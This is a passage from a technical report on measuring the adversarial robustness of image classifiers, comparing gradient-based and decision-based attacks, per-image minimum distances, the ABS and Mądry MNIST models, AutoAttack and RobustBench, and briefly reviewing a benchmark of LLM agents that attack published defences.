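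More queries don't help a run that has settled in a poor local minimum, but starting new runs may. If each run has a 30% chance of reaching the nearest minimum, five independent runs will all miss it about 17% of the time.

Much of the Boundary Attack's computation also goes into pixels that have no effect on the label. Its starting noise and random steps alter every pixel, and any change left in the irrelevant ones adds to the distance. Suppose that 588 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are irrelevant, and that the shortest adversarial change to the other 196 has length 1.3. If the attack stops while each irrelevant pixel is still off by 0.05, these remaining changes have a combined length of 1.21. The total distance is then 1.78, which is 37% too long.

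Resetting pixels one at a time, as the Pointwise Attack does, would remove such leftovers with at most a few hundred queries. Learning which random steps suit a particular model, as Brendel and colleagues suggest, should also help. These leftovers may partly explain why the Pointwise Attack found the shorter L2 distance on the MNIST network that turns every pixel black or white.

Labels that vary between calls cause a different problem. Suppose a model adds random noise to its input and mislabels a certain image in 80% of calls. The Boundary Attack checks the label twice per step, on two different images. Even if the model mislabels each of them in 80% of calls, the attack rejects the step 36% of the time. It then shortens its steps as if the boundary were curved, and may stop early. HopSkipJump is also vulnerable, because one misleading label during its search along a line sends it into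 the wrong half of the interval.

Random labels can also make a distance too short. An image that the model mislabels in only 5% of calls will sometimes pass the attack's test by luck, and the attack then keeps it. A distance for a random model therefore means little without a rule for how often the model has to be wrong. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required ten wrong answers out of ten. An image with a 90% error rate passes that test only 35% of the time, so such a strict rule gives longer distances.

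Brendel and colleagues had hoped that decision-based attacks would cope better than other attacks with randomness in the model. About a year later, Carlini and colleagues said that such randomness was the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. Averaging the gradient over many random draws may well work better on these models.

### What a disagreement implies

The likely explanation depends on which attack found the shorter distance and on how many images:

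| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient-based attack is shorter on nearly every image | The decision-based attack has not converged | More queries, or simply use the gradient-based result |
| The decision-based attack is much shorter on many images | Gradient masking, or poor settings for the gradient-based attack | A different loss, other step sizes, the remedies for masking |
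| The decision-based attack is shorter on a few images | The gradient-based attack stopped in poor local minima there | Random starting points |
| The gradient-based attack fails at any distance | The attack doesn't work on this model | The same attack on the logits, or on a similar undefended model |
| The two agree | Both are near the minimum, or both have failed | A third kind of attack, or a proof of a lower bound |

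The comparison has to be made image by image, because medians can hide the pattern. Take five images with these distances:

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Decision-based | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The gradient-based attack has the lower median distance, but on the last two images the decision-based attack found adversarial examples less than half as far away. Something about those images keeps the gradient-based search from finding the closer examples.

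Carlini and colleagues call a result like the one in the second row of the pattern table strong evidence for gradient masking. That seems right when the difference is large, as on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where DeepFool's distance is about six times the Boundary Attack's. A small difference is weaker evidence because it may only be due to poor attack settings. That was probably the case when Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with its default settings.

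Two attacks can also agree when both overestimate robustness, especially if they are of the same kind. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, tested networks built from ReLUs, a standard component that replaces negative values with zero. Robust accuracy under their attack, which doesn't use gradient descent, was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Where it was lower, PGD and Carlini–Wagner had overestimated robustness, even if their results matched.

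### Diagnostic checks

Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes several inventors of the attacks in this report, published a long checklist for people who test defences. These checks bear most directly on measured distances:

- Double the number of iterations. If the distances get shorter, the attack had not converged.
- Remove the limit on the size of the change. Every attack should then succeed on every image, since it could turn the image into a real member of another class.
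- Increase the budget in steps. The success rate should never fall.
- Compare an iterative attack with a single-step one. The iterative attack should do better.
- Run at least one attack without gradients and one that uses only labels. There should be very few images on which they succeed and a gradient-based attack fails.
- Try random noise, with at least 10,000 draws per image. It should not find adversarial examples that the attack missed.
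- Start from several random points. This can shorten the distance by about 10%, and ten starting points have been enough in earlier work.
- For a random model, fix the randomness to one value. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't what is stopping it.

Some limits on robustness apply to every model. An L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so no model can do better than guessing against changes of that size. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so an attack with a median distance above 9 has failed, however robust the network is.

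Each check catches only some errors. Doubling the iterations reveals a slow search, but not one with a gradient of zero, which returns the same result after twice as many steps. Removing the limit on perturbation size reveals an attack that can't succeed at all, but not one that succeeds on every image at three times the necessary distance. Such overestimates are the more likely problem when the aim is to measure distance. Of these checks, only comparing different kinds of attack can reveal them directly, and only if one attack finds a smaller distance.

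Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check, and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one. They also see little value in running many nearly identical attacks, since these tend to fail together.

Not everyone accepts the checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises a defence called Sabre and includes the defenders' replies to the checklist. They say that gradient-free and label-only attacks were outside their threat model, which covered only gradient-based attacks. This is a weak reason for leaving them out, because an attacker who can compute a model's gradients can also read its labels and so use both kinds of attack.

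### Fitting the attack to the defence

Every attack assumes that the model's loss has a usable gradient, that its labels are stable, or that a higher loss means a wrong label is closer. A new defence can violate any of these assumptions, and an attack that works well on ordinary networks may then fail for reasons unrelated to the decision boundary. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because it is designed to defeat the finished defence.

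By 2020 most researchers had accepted this in principle. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, in most cases to the level of a comparable undefended network.

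They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many defenders had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor indicator of misclassification, so even the image with the highest loss could have been classified correctly.

One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values survive and make the loss jump. The gradient therefore describes only the small flat region between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random changes to the image for each estimate. At an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the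 ordinary version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version, which is far below what adversarial training achieves without the defence.

The defenders used attacks from a substitute model for their gradient-free test. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best such attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Running a decision-based attack until it converged would have been a more useful check.

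Another defence adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if its label changes too easily. This can catch attacks like Carlini–Wagner, which stop right at the decision boundary, where a little noise often changes the label back. The defence reportedly detected 71.4% of attacks, but an attack designed to evade the detector fooled the classifier every time and was never detected. An adversarial example against such a model should count only if it also gets past the detector. A standard minimum-norm attack doesn't account for the detector, so its distance describes the classifier alone and may underestimate the distance needed to fool the whole system.

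Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate a range of ideas, so their results don't show what share of all defences would fail. But they do show that people who build a defence often test it with adaptive attacks that are too weak. Part of the reason may be that someone who has spent months on a defence has little wish to see it broken.

### Can AI agents adapt the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this claim with AI agents built on large language models. An agent receives the description and code of a published image-classifier defence and must produce adversarial images that defeat it. Scoring is simple, because running the defended model on the images shows whether they fool it.

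To build the benchmark, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could run the code from only 46 of those papers, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose code is deliberately short and easy to read.

In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course ones. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores:

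| Agent | Course defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two models performed almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. So success on clean teaching examples is a poor predictor of success on research code, which is often badly documented and hard to run. Both models are more than a year old, so newer agents may well do better.

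The scores may partly reflect attacks that a language model saw in training, since other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences. The benchmark's creators doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper didn't significantly improve its success rate. They also warn that a successful attack doesn't definitively break the defence, since they may have simplified some implementations or chosen poor settings for them. Some defences can also be broken by attacks that don't use gradients, so success doesn't always require the careful analysis that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind.

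Even so, a score of 37% means the process can be automated for a substantial minority of defences. Agents could become a useful addition to the standard attacks for measuring a new model's robustness, since any closer adversarial example they find lowers the upper bound.

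## Taking the smallest distance over many attacks

No attack finds the shortest distance on every model, or even on every image for one model. Researchers therefore often run several attacks and keep the smallest distance found for each image, called the per-sample minimum. Its median over the images is still an upper bound on the true median, but it can be much lower than the median of the best single attack.

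### Combining image by image

Let dᵢ(a) be the distance that attack a finds for image i. The per-sample minimum is

> dᵢ = min over attacks a of dᵢ(a)

and the combined median is the median of these values over the test images. Suppose two attacks return these distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
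| Attack B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Using either attack alone would give a median distance of 4. Taking the smaller distance for each image gives a median of 1, because each attack finds a close adversarial example for two images that the other handles badly.

Robust accuracy works the same way. At a budget of 2, each attack alone leaves 3/5 of the images correctly classified, and the two together leave 1/5. If two attacks leave robust accuracies r₁ and r₂, the combined accuracy can be anywhere from r₁ + r₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of r₁ and r₂. It is lowest when the attacks never succeed on the same image, as here, and highest when the stronger attack succeeds on every image that the weaker one does. One median or one accuracy per attack is not enough to calculate the combined figure, so whoever runs the attacks has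 to keep the distance for every image.

One can also take the smallest distance over several random starts or settings of a single attack, as with the ten runs of the Pointwise Attack on each image.

### Six models on MNIST

Schott and colleagues measured six MNIST models this way in three norms:

- an ordinary convolutional network (CNN);
- a Binary CNN, which turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before classifying the image;
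- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares the image with the training images;
- the network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released after training it against L∞ changes of up to 0.3, called the Mądry network below;
- ABS, their own model;
- Binary ABS, a version of ABS that turns every pixel black or white.

ABS stands for analysis by synthesis. It has one variational autoencoder for each digit, which is a network that learns to generate images of that digit from a short list of numbers called a latent code. To classify an image x, the model looks for the code with which each class can best reproduce it. Leaving out constants, the score of class c is

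> max over z of [ −D(z) − ‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) ]

where G_c(z) is the image that class c generates from the code z, D(z) is a penalty for unusual codes, and σ sets how much a mismatch counts. The search tries 8,000 random codes per class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

A small change to x changes its distance from any generated image only slightly, so the scores can't change abruptly. But an attacker who wants the gradient of a score has to differentiate through the whole search, which takes too much computation in practice. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give their model an unfair advantage.

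To make up for it, they ran most of the gradient-based attacks a second time with numerically estimated gradients, which works on any model, and transferred adversarial examples from a substitute network. They also designed an attack for ABS, called Latent Descent. At each step, it finds the most likely wrong class and blends the image 1% of the way towards the image that the model generates for that class. Once the label changes, it searches along the line back to the original image.

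These are the median L2 distances. A dash means that they did not run the attack on that model:

| Attack | CNN | Binary CNN | Nearest neighbour | Mądry network | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 3.4 | ∞ | 5.4 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| Boundary | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Pointwise | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
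| One gradient step | 1.4 | 1.4 | – | ∞ | – | – |
| One step, estimated gradient | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | ∞ | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 1.0 | – | 9.0 | – | – |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| BIM | 1.1 | 1.0 | – | 4.8 | – | – |
| BIM, estimated gradients | 1.1 | ∞ | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Latent Descent | – | – | – | – | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Smallest per image | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

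On the Mądry network, DeepFool gives a median distance of 9.0, BIM 4.8, the Pointwise Attack 1.9 and the Boundary Attack 1.4. The paper that introduced the network had reported a median above 5, which Schott and colleagues attribute to the lack of an attack like the Boundary Attack. On the Binary CNN, DeepFool gives a smaller median than the Boundary Attack, 1.0 compared with 3.3.

With the Boundary Attack alone, Binary ABS would look by far the most robust of the six models and the Binary CNN second, but in the combined results they are fourth and last. Every attack run on all six models overstated the combined median distance by a factor of about three or more on at least one model.

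However, the combined median is never much lower than the median for the best single attack on each model. It is 0.1 lower on the nearest-neighbour classifier and both ABS models, and the same, to one decimal place, on the other three. The five-image example is therefore an extreme case. Running many attacks on these models helped mostly because the set included one that worked, which nobody could have picked reliably in advance.

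### Results across the three norms

In L∞, the attack set was FGSM, DeepFool, BIM, a version of BIM with momentum, the same four with estimated gradients, and transfer attacks. In L0 it was only the Pointwise Attack and salt-and-pepper noise. The combined medians, with the accuracy at one threshold per norm in brackets, were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | L2 (at 1.5) | L∞ (at 0.3) | L0 (at 12 pixels) |
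|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 1.1 (8%) | 0.08 (0%) | 9 (19%) |
| Binary CNN | 98.5% | 0.9 (3%) | 0.34 (64%) | 11 (38%) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 (53%) | 0.19 (22%) | 10 (34%) |
| Mądry network | 98.8% | 1.4 (35%) | 0.34 (88%) | 4 (0%) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 (39%) | 0.44 (77%) | 36 (82%) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 (80%) | 0.23 (8%) | 22 (78%) |

At an L∞ threshold of 0.3, the Mądry network is more accurate than Binary ABS (88% compared with 77%), but its median adversarial distance is shorter (0.34 compared with 0.44). The Mądry network was also trained against perturbations of up to 0.3. According to Schott and colleagues, a threshold of 0.35 would strongly favour Binary ABS.

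Binary ABS's L∞ result comes partly from converting the input to black and white, because no change below 0.5 can flip a pixel that starts out fully black or white. Without this step, ABS has an L∞ median of only 0.23. The same step gives the Binary CNN an L∞ median equal to the Mądry network's without adversarial training. L∞ robustness on MNIST is therefore a rather poor sign that a model recognises digits the way people do.

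The Mądry network is the weakest of the six in L0, with a median distance of 4 pixels. Changing 4 pixels gives an L2 distance of at most 2, so the network's true L2 median is at most 2, and DeepFool's estimate of 9.0 must be too high.

None of the three sets included the Carlini–Wagner attack. For L0, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) points out that the CNN's median of 9 pixels is comparable to the mean of 8.5 that Carlini and Wagner reported. The similarity is mildly reassuring at best, because the networks differ and one figure is a median and the other a mean.

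### A lower bound for ABS

For the two ABS models, Schott and colleagues also estimated a distance within which no adversarial example exists. The idea is easiest to see without the penalty D(z). Let r be the distance from the image to the best match that the correct class can generate, and let d be the distance to the best match from a rival class. A change of length ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε, so the rival can't catch up until

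> ε = (d − r) / 2

If r is 3 and d is 5, every change shorter than 1 leaves the label unchanged. The full formula also includes the penalty and takes the smallest value over all rival classes.

The bound averages 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the MNIST test set. The combined median from the attacks on ABS is 2.3, more than three times as large, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the bound is a mean and Schott and colleagues give no mean for the attacks. The bound also assumes that the search has found the rival's closest image. If it has missed a closer one, d and the bound are both too large. Schott and colleagues consider this unlikely because the latent codes are short and the search starts from many points.

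The bound is probably loose as well. A change of length (d − r)/2 is enough only if it moves the image directly away from the correct class's best match and directly towards the rival's, and these directions rarely coincide. The true distances for ABS could therefore be well above 0.69 or well below 2.3, and we can't tell which from these figures.

### Later attacks on the same models

For the Mądry network in L∞, there is a record of how the measured robustness fell over time. Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and published the results on a leaderboard. Some of the entries were:

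| Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, one run | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 50 random starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Over almost four years, new attacks lowered the result by only 1.6 percentage points (162 of the 10,000 test images) compared with PGD with 50 starts. The leaderboard closed to submissions in May 2022. Each entry is a single set of adversarial images, so combining all the submissions image by image would probably give a figure slightly below 88%.

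The L2 results for the same network were far less stable, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why. They trained new networks with the same design and measured accuracy on 1,000 images under L2 changes of up to 2:

| Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 10.4% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
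| Against L∞ changes | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Against L2 changes | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Against L∞, L1 and L2 changes | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The Boundary Attack shows that the network trained against L∞ changes is almost as fragile to L2 changes as the standard network. Judged by PGD or Carlini–Wagner, it appears to resist L2 changes better than the network trained against them. Adding Carlini–Wagner to the attacks on the Mądry network would therefore probably have changed little.

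Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of the L∞-trained network had learned to threshold pixel brightness. Nearly all of its effective filters output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black, so L∞ changes below 0.3 never switch these filters on. An L2 attack can push a few pixels past 0.3, but until it does, the gradient through the filters is zero, so the attack can't use it to choose which pixels to change. The Boundary and Pointwise attacks start from images in which many pixels are already past the threshold.

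Schott and colleagues described the Mądry network as overfitting to the L∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh call this kind of criticism somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. They are right about the training, but a user who sees the network described as "adversarially robust", with no norm specified, would still be misled.

The ABS models have held up less well in L0. *Sparse-RS* tested them with its random search on 100 images, with five restarts and a budget of 12 pixels:

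| Attack | Error, ABS | Error, Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 31% | 23% |
| CornerSearch | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | 55% | 51% |

The Pointwise figures supposedly come from Schott and colleagues, but the accuracies in the table above imply errors of 22% and 18%. The random search did much better in either case. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) also reports a robust accuracy of 45% for ABS at 12 pixels, down from the earlier 78%.

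An error above 50% at 12 pixels means that the median L0 distance on those images is at most 12. The Pointwise Attack had given medians of 22 for ABS and 36.5 for Binary ABS. With only 100 images, the sampling error is about ten percentage points, so the median over the whole test set could be somewhat above 12. But a median near 12 is below the 25 pixels that were typically enough to make people see a different digit, whereas the earlier median for Binary ABS had seemed to be above that level.

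### How to read a combined distance

Adding an attack to the set can lower the combined distance but never raise it, because adding a number to a list can't raise its minimum. A published figure therefore depends on which attacks were used. A model reported at 2.3 may later be reported at 1.9 because someone tested it with more attacks, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

The combined distance is still only an upper bound on the true minimum, however many attacks are included. In a comparison of L2 attacks on MNIST networks, Croce and colleagues took the lowest robust accuracy that any attack reached as the reference. The second-best attack, a very long version of PGD, overstated robust accuracy by 10.11% on average and by 50.4% in the worst case. If they had left out their own attack, the reference would have been too high on some networks, and they could not have detected this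 from the remaining results.

If one attack returns invalid images at distances that are too short, taking the minimum will select them over the correct results of the other attacks. Every example therefore needs a check on the model's label, the pixel range and the distance before it enters the minimum. Models with random outputs need extra care, because each additional attack gives an image another chance to be mislabelled by luck.

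#### Equal effort

A comparison of two models is fair only if the attacks come about equally close to the minimum distance on both. Suppose the true distance is 1.0 for every image on both models, and each run of an attack has a 30% chance of finding it and otherwise returns 1.5. If we run the attack once per image on the first model, the median distance is 1.5. If we run it ten times per image on the second and keep the smallest distance, it misses the true distance on only about 3% of images, so the median is 1.0. The first model then looks 50% more robust, although both are equally robust.

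Running the same list of attacks on both models doesn't guarantee equal effort. The ordinary CNN was tested with ten kinds of L2 attack and ABS with only eight, because three of the CNN's attacks needed exact gradients and one of the ABS attacks was specific to ABS. Attacks can also make fewer queries to a slow model in the same computing time, and ABS is slow because it runs a long search for every prediction. Attack settings matter too, so Brendel and colleagues tuned every attack in their comparison.

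The L0 results show how attack effort can differ between papers. Randomized ablation is a defence that classifies many copies of an image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels visible, and takes a vote. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* tested it with the Pointwise Attack, partly to allow a direct comparison with Schott and colleagues, and concluded that it was significantly more robust than any of their models. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* reports Pointwise medians of 31 pixels for randomized ablation, 22 for ABS and 36 for Binary ABS. These figures are comparable because they come from the same attack. But the same 2022 paper could not run the stronger Sparse-RS attack on randomized ablation. Comparing the 31 pixels with the newer results for ABS would therefore favour randomized ablation, because it was tested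 with the weaker attack.

#### Attacks built for one model

An attack designed for one model brings that model's measured distance closer to the true minimum, which helps when measuring that model alone. In a ranking, it puts the model at a disadvantage unless the others also face tailored attacks.

Latent Descent mattered little. Its median distance on ABS was 2.7, larger than the 2.4 from DeepFool with estimated gradients, so leaving it out could have raised the combined median from 2.3 to 2.4 at most. Schott and colleagues also adjusted the adversarial examples for the two models that turn pixels black or white, moving every changed pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5. This shortens the distance without changing the label, but it works only on those models.

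Reporting each attack's result next to the combined one, as they did, shows how much a tailored attack contributed and lets readers compare two models on the attacks used against both.

#### Separate norms

The minimum has to be taken over distances in the same norm, because distances in different norms aren't comparable. Making a model more robust in one norm can also make it less robust in another. For a simple two-class problem, Tramèr and Boneh prove that the sum of a classifier's accuracy under a certain L∞ change and its accuracy under a certain L1 change can't exceed 100%.

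Accuracies under fixed budgets can be combined across norms, because each is a share of images. An image counts towards the combined accuracy only if no attack in any of the norms succeeds within that norm's budget. With budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2, the network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L∞ changes had 91.1% accuracy in L∞, 12.1% in L1 and 11.3% in L2, and its combined accuracy was 6.8%. Their best network, which was trained on the most harmful of the three kinds of change for each image, had a combined accuracy of 52.4%.

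Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, reached 58.4% at the same budgets. Their training attack tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They reported 42.1% for the best of the earlier approaches, which included ABS and simpler mixtures of attacks. This is ten points below what Tramèr and Boneh had reported for their own mixture. Stronger attacks or differences in training could explain the drop, so the 58.4% should be compared with the 42.1% from the same paper, not with Tramèr and Boneh's figure.

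Even the overall figure covers only attackers who use one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let an attacker mix a smaller L∞ change with a smaller rotation and shift. On an MNIST network trained to resist both kinds of change, accuracy fell from 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one to 62.6% when it could mix them.

### Can some of the attacks be left out?

Running many attacks takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know which ones are redundant. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and two networks. They measured how each attack changed the images, using four Lp norms and eight measures of image quality, then tested whether attacks that made similar changes also had similar success rates and were equally easy to detect. Only a few attacks with nearly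 identical mathematics formed groups. They concluded that removing any attacks from the set compromises the evaluation.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which shows only that how the changes look is a poor guide to which attacks are interchangeable. To find out whether an attack is redundant, one has to remove it and see how far the combined result rises. On the MNIST models, removing most of the attacks would have changed little as long as the best one for each model stayed in.

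### AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies the per-sample minimum at a fixed budget ε. The smallest distance the attacks find for an image is within ε exactly when at least one attack succeeds within ε, so the share of images on which every attack fails is one point on the combined robustness curve. A fixed budget also saves computation, because once one attack succeeds on an image there is no need to run the others, whereas a search for the smallest distance has to run them all.

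Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. They chose four attacks:

| Attack | Type | Amount of search per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | Gradient-based | 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR loss, targeted | Gradient-based | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
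| FAB, targeted | Gradient-based, minimum-norm | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Score-based random search | 5,000 queries |

An image that survives all four has therefore faced 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset steps (22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run). If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. The long early steps explore the whole allowed region before shorter steps refine the best result.

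The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with large logits. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in order and z_y is the correct class's, the untargeted version is

> DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

For a correctly classified image with top logits of 10, 8 and 4, this is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/600, which is the same value. Cross-entropy and the plain logit gap both change under this rescaling.

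On 43 networks trained against L∞ changes, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than the automatic step size did.

Some of the robust accuracies under L∞ changes, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.031 on CIFAR-10, were:

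| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry network | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained by the same group | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, defence 1 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, defence 2 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
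| CIFAR-10, defence 3 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, defence 4 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |

On defence 3, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, came within two percentage points of the combined figure. On defence 2, Square Attack was the weakest of the four. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable, never trailing the best attack by more than 12 points on any model. Each of the other three trailed the best attack by at least 59 points on at least one model.

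Croce and Hein tested 49 non-random models, and the combined accuracy was below the published figure for all but one. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a version of PGD with 180 restarts. As in the MNIST study, combining the attacks improved only slightly on the best single attack for each model, by at most 2.2 points.

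For models with random outputs, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 calculations. For each image, they used the attack that did best on average over five runs, so that a lucky mislabelling would not count as a success. They also largely dropped FAB, because it stops so close to the boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not a definitive evaluation. On the Mądry network, accuracy was 88.50% under AutoAttack's combined attacks and 88.00% under the best attack on the public leaderboard, so AutoAttack overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least half a percentage point. The error can be much larger on defences that need an adaptive attack.

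An AutoAttack result also gives limited information about distance. The 44.0% robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network shows only that its median L∞ distance is at most 8/255.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking based on AutoAttack, so that every listed model is tested the same way. This reduces much of the problem of unequal effort, because developers no longer choose the attacks for their own models. The ranking covers image classifiers under L∞ and L2 changes, as well as common image corruptions not designed by an attacker. When the paper was written, the site had results for more than 120 models, and more than 80 of them could be downloaded through an accompanying software library.

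*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the site lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best-known accuracy. The best-known accuracy can reflect stronger attacks. It is the better estimate for a single model because it is the lower of two upper bounds on its robust accuracy. The AutoAttack figure is often fairer for comparing models, since attackers have studied some defences far more than others.

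The 2022 paper's method, AutoAE, is also meant to improve on the choice of attacks, since Croce and Hein picked their four by hand. It builds the set automatically from AutoAttack's components, aiming for a high success rate in few steps. An automatic search can find a more efficient combination, but the result depends on the models used in the search, and a new defence may defeat every attack in the set.

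According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, but it lists only robust models, with no ordinary ones for comparison. Readers therefore can't see how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* added ordinary models and found that the newest robust models come closer to them in clean accuracy than early robust models did, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

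## How far the attacks stop from the true minimum

On small networks, a solver can compute the true minimal distance, so researchers can measure how far an attack overshoots it. Good single attacks typically find distances that are 6% to 20% too long. Taking the shortest distance that any of several attacks finds for each image reduces the error to 2% to 5%. On large networks the exact calculation takes too long, so researchers have to rely on certified lower bounds or compare the attacks with each other.

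### Computing the exact minimum

The solvers work on networks built from ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which ReLUs are on, the network becomes linear, and the smallest change to the input that alters the label is easy to find. The true minimum is the smallest result over all on-off combinations.

Take a network with one input pixel and two ReLUs, in which a change δ to the pixel leaves the correct class with a lead of

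> 0.4 − ReLU(δ) − ReLU(−δ)

If only the first ReLU is on, the lead is 0.4 − δ, and the label changes at δ = 0.4. If only the second is on, the label changes at δ = −0.4. The other two combinations require δ = 0, where the lead is still 0.4. The minimal distance is therefore exactly 0.4. A gradient-based attack starting at δ = 0 might not move, because software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero.

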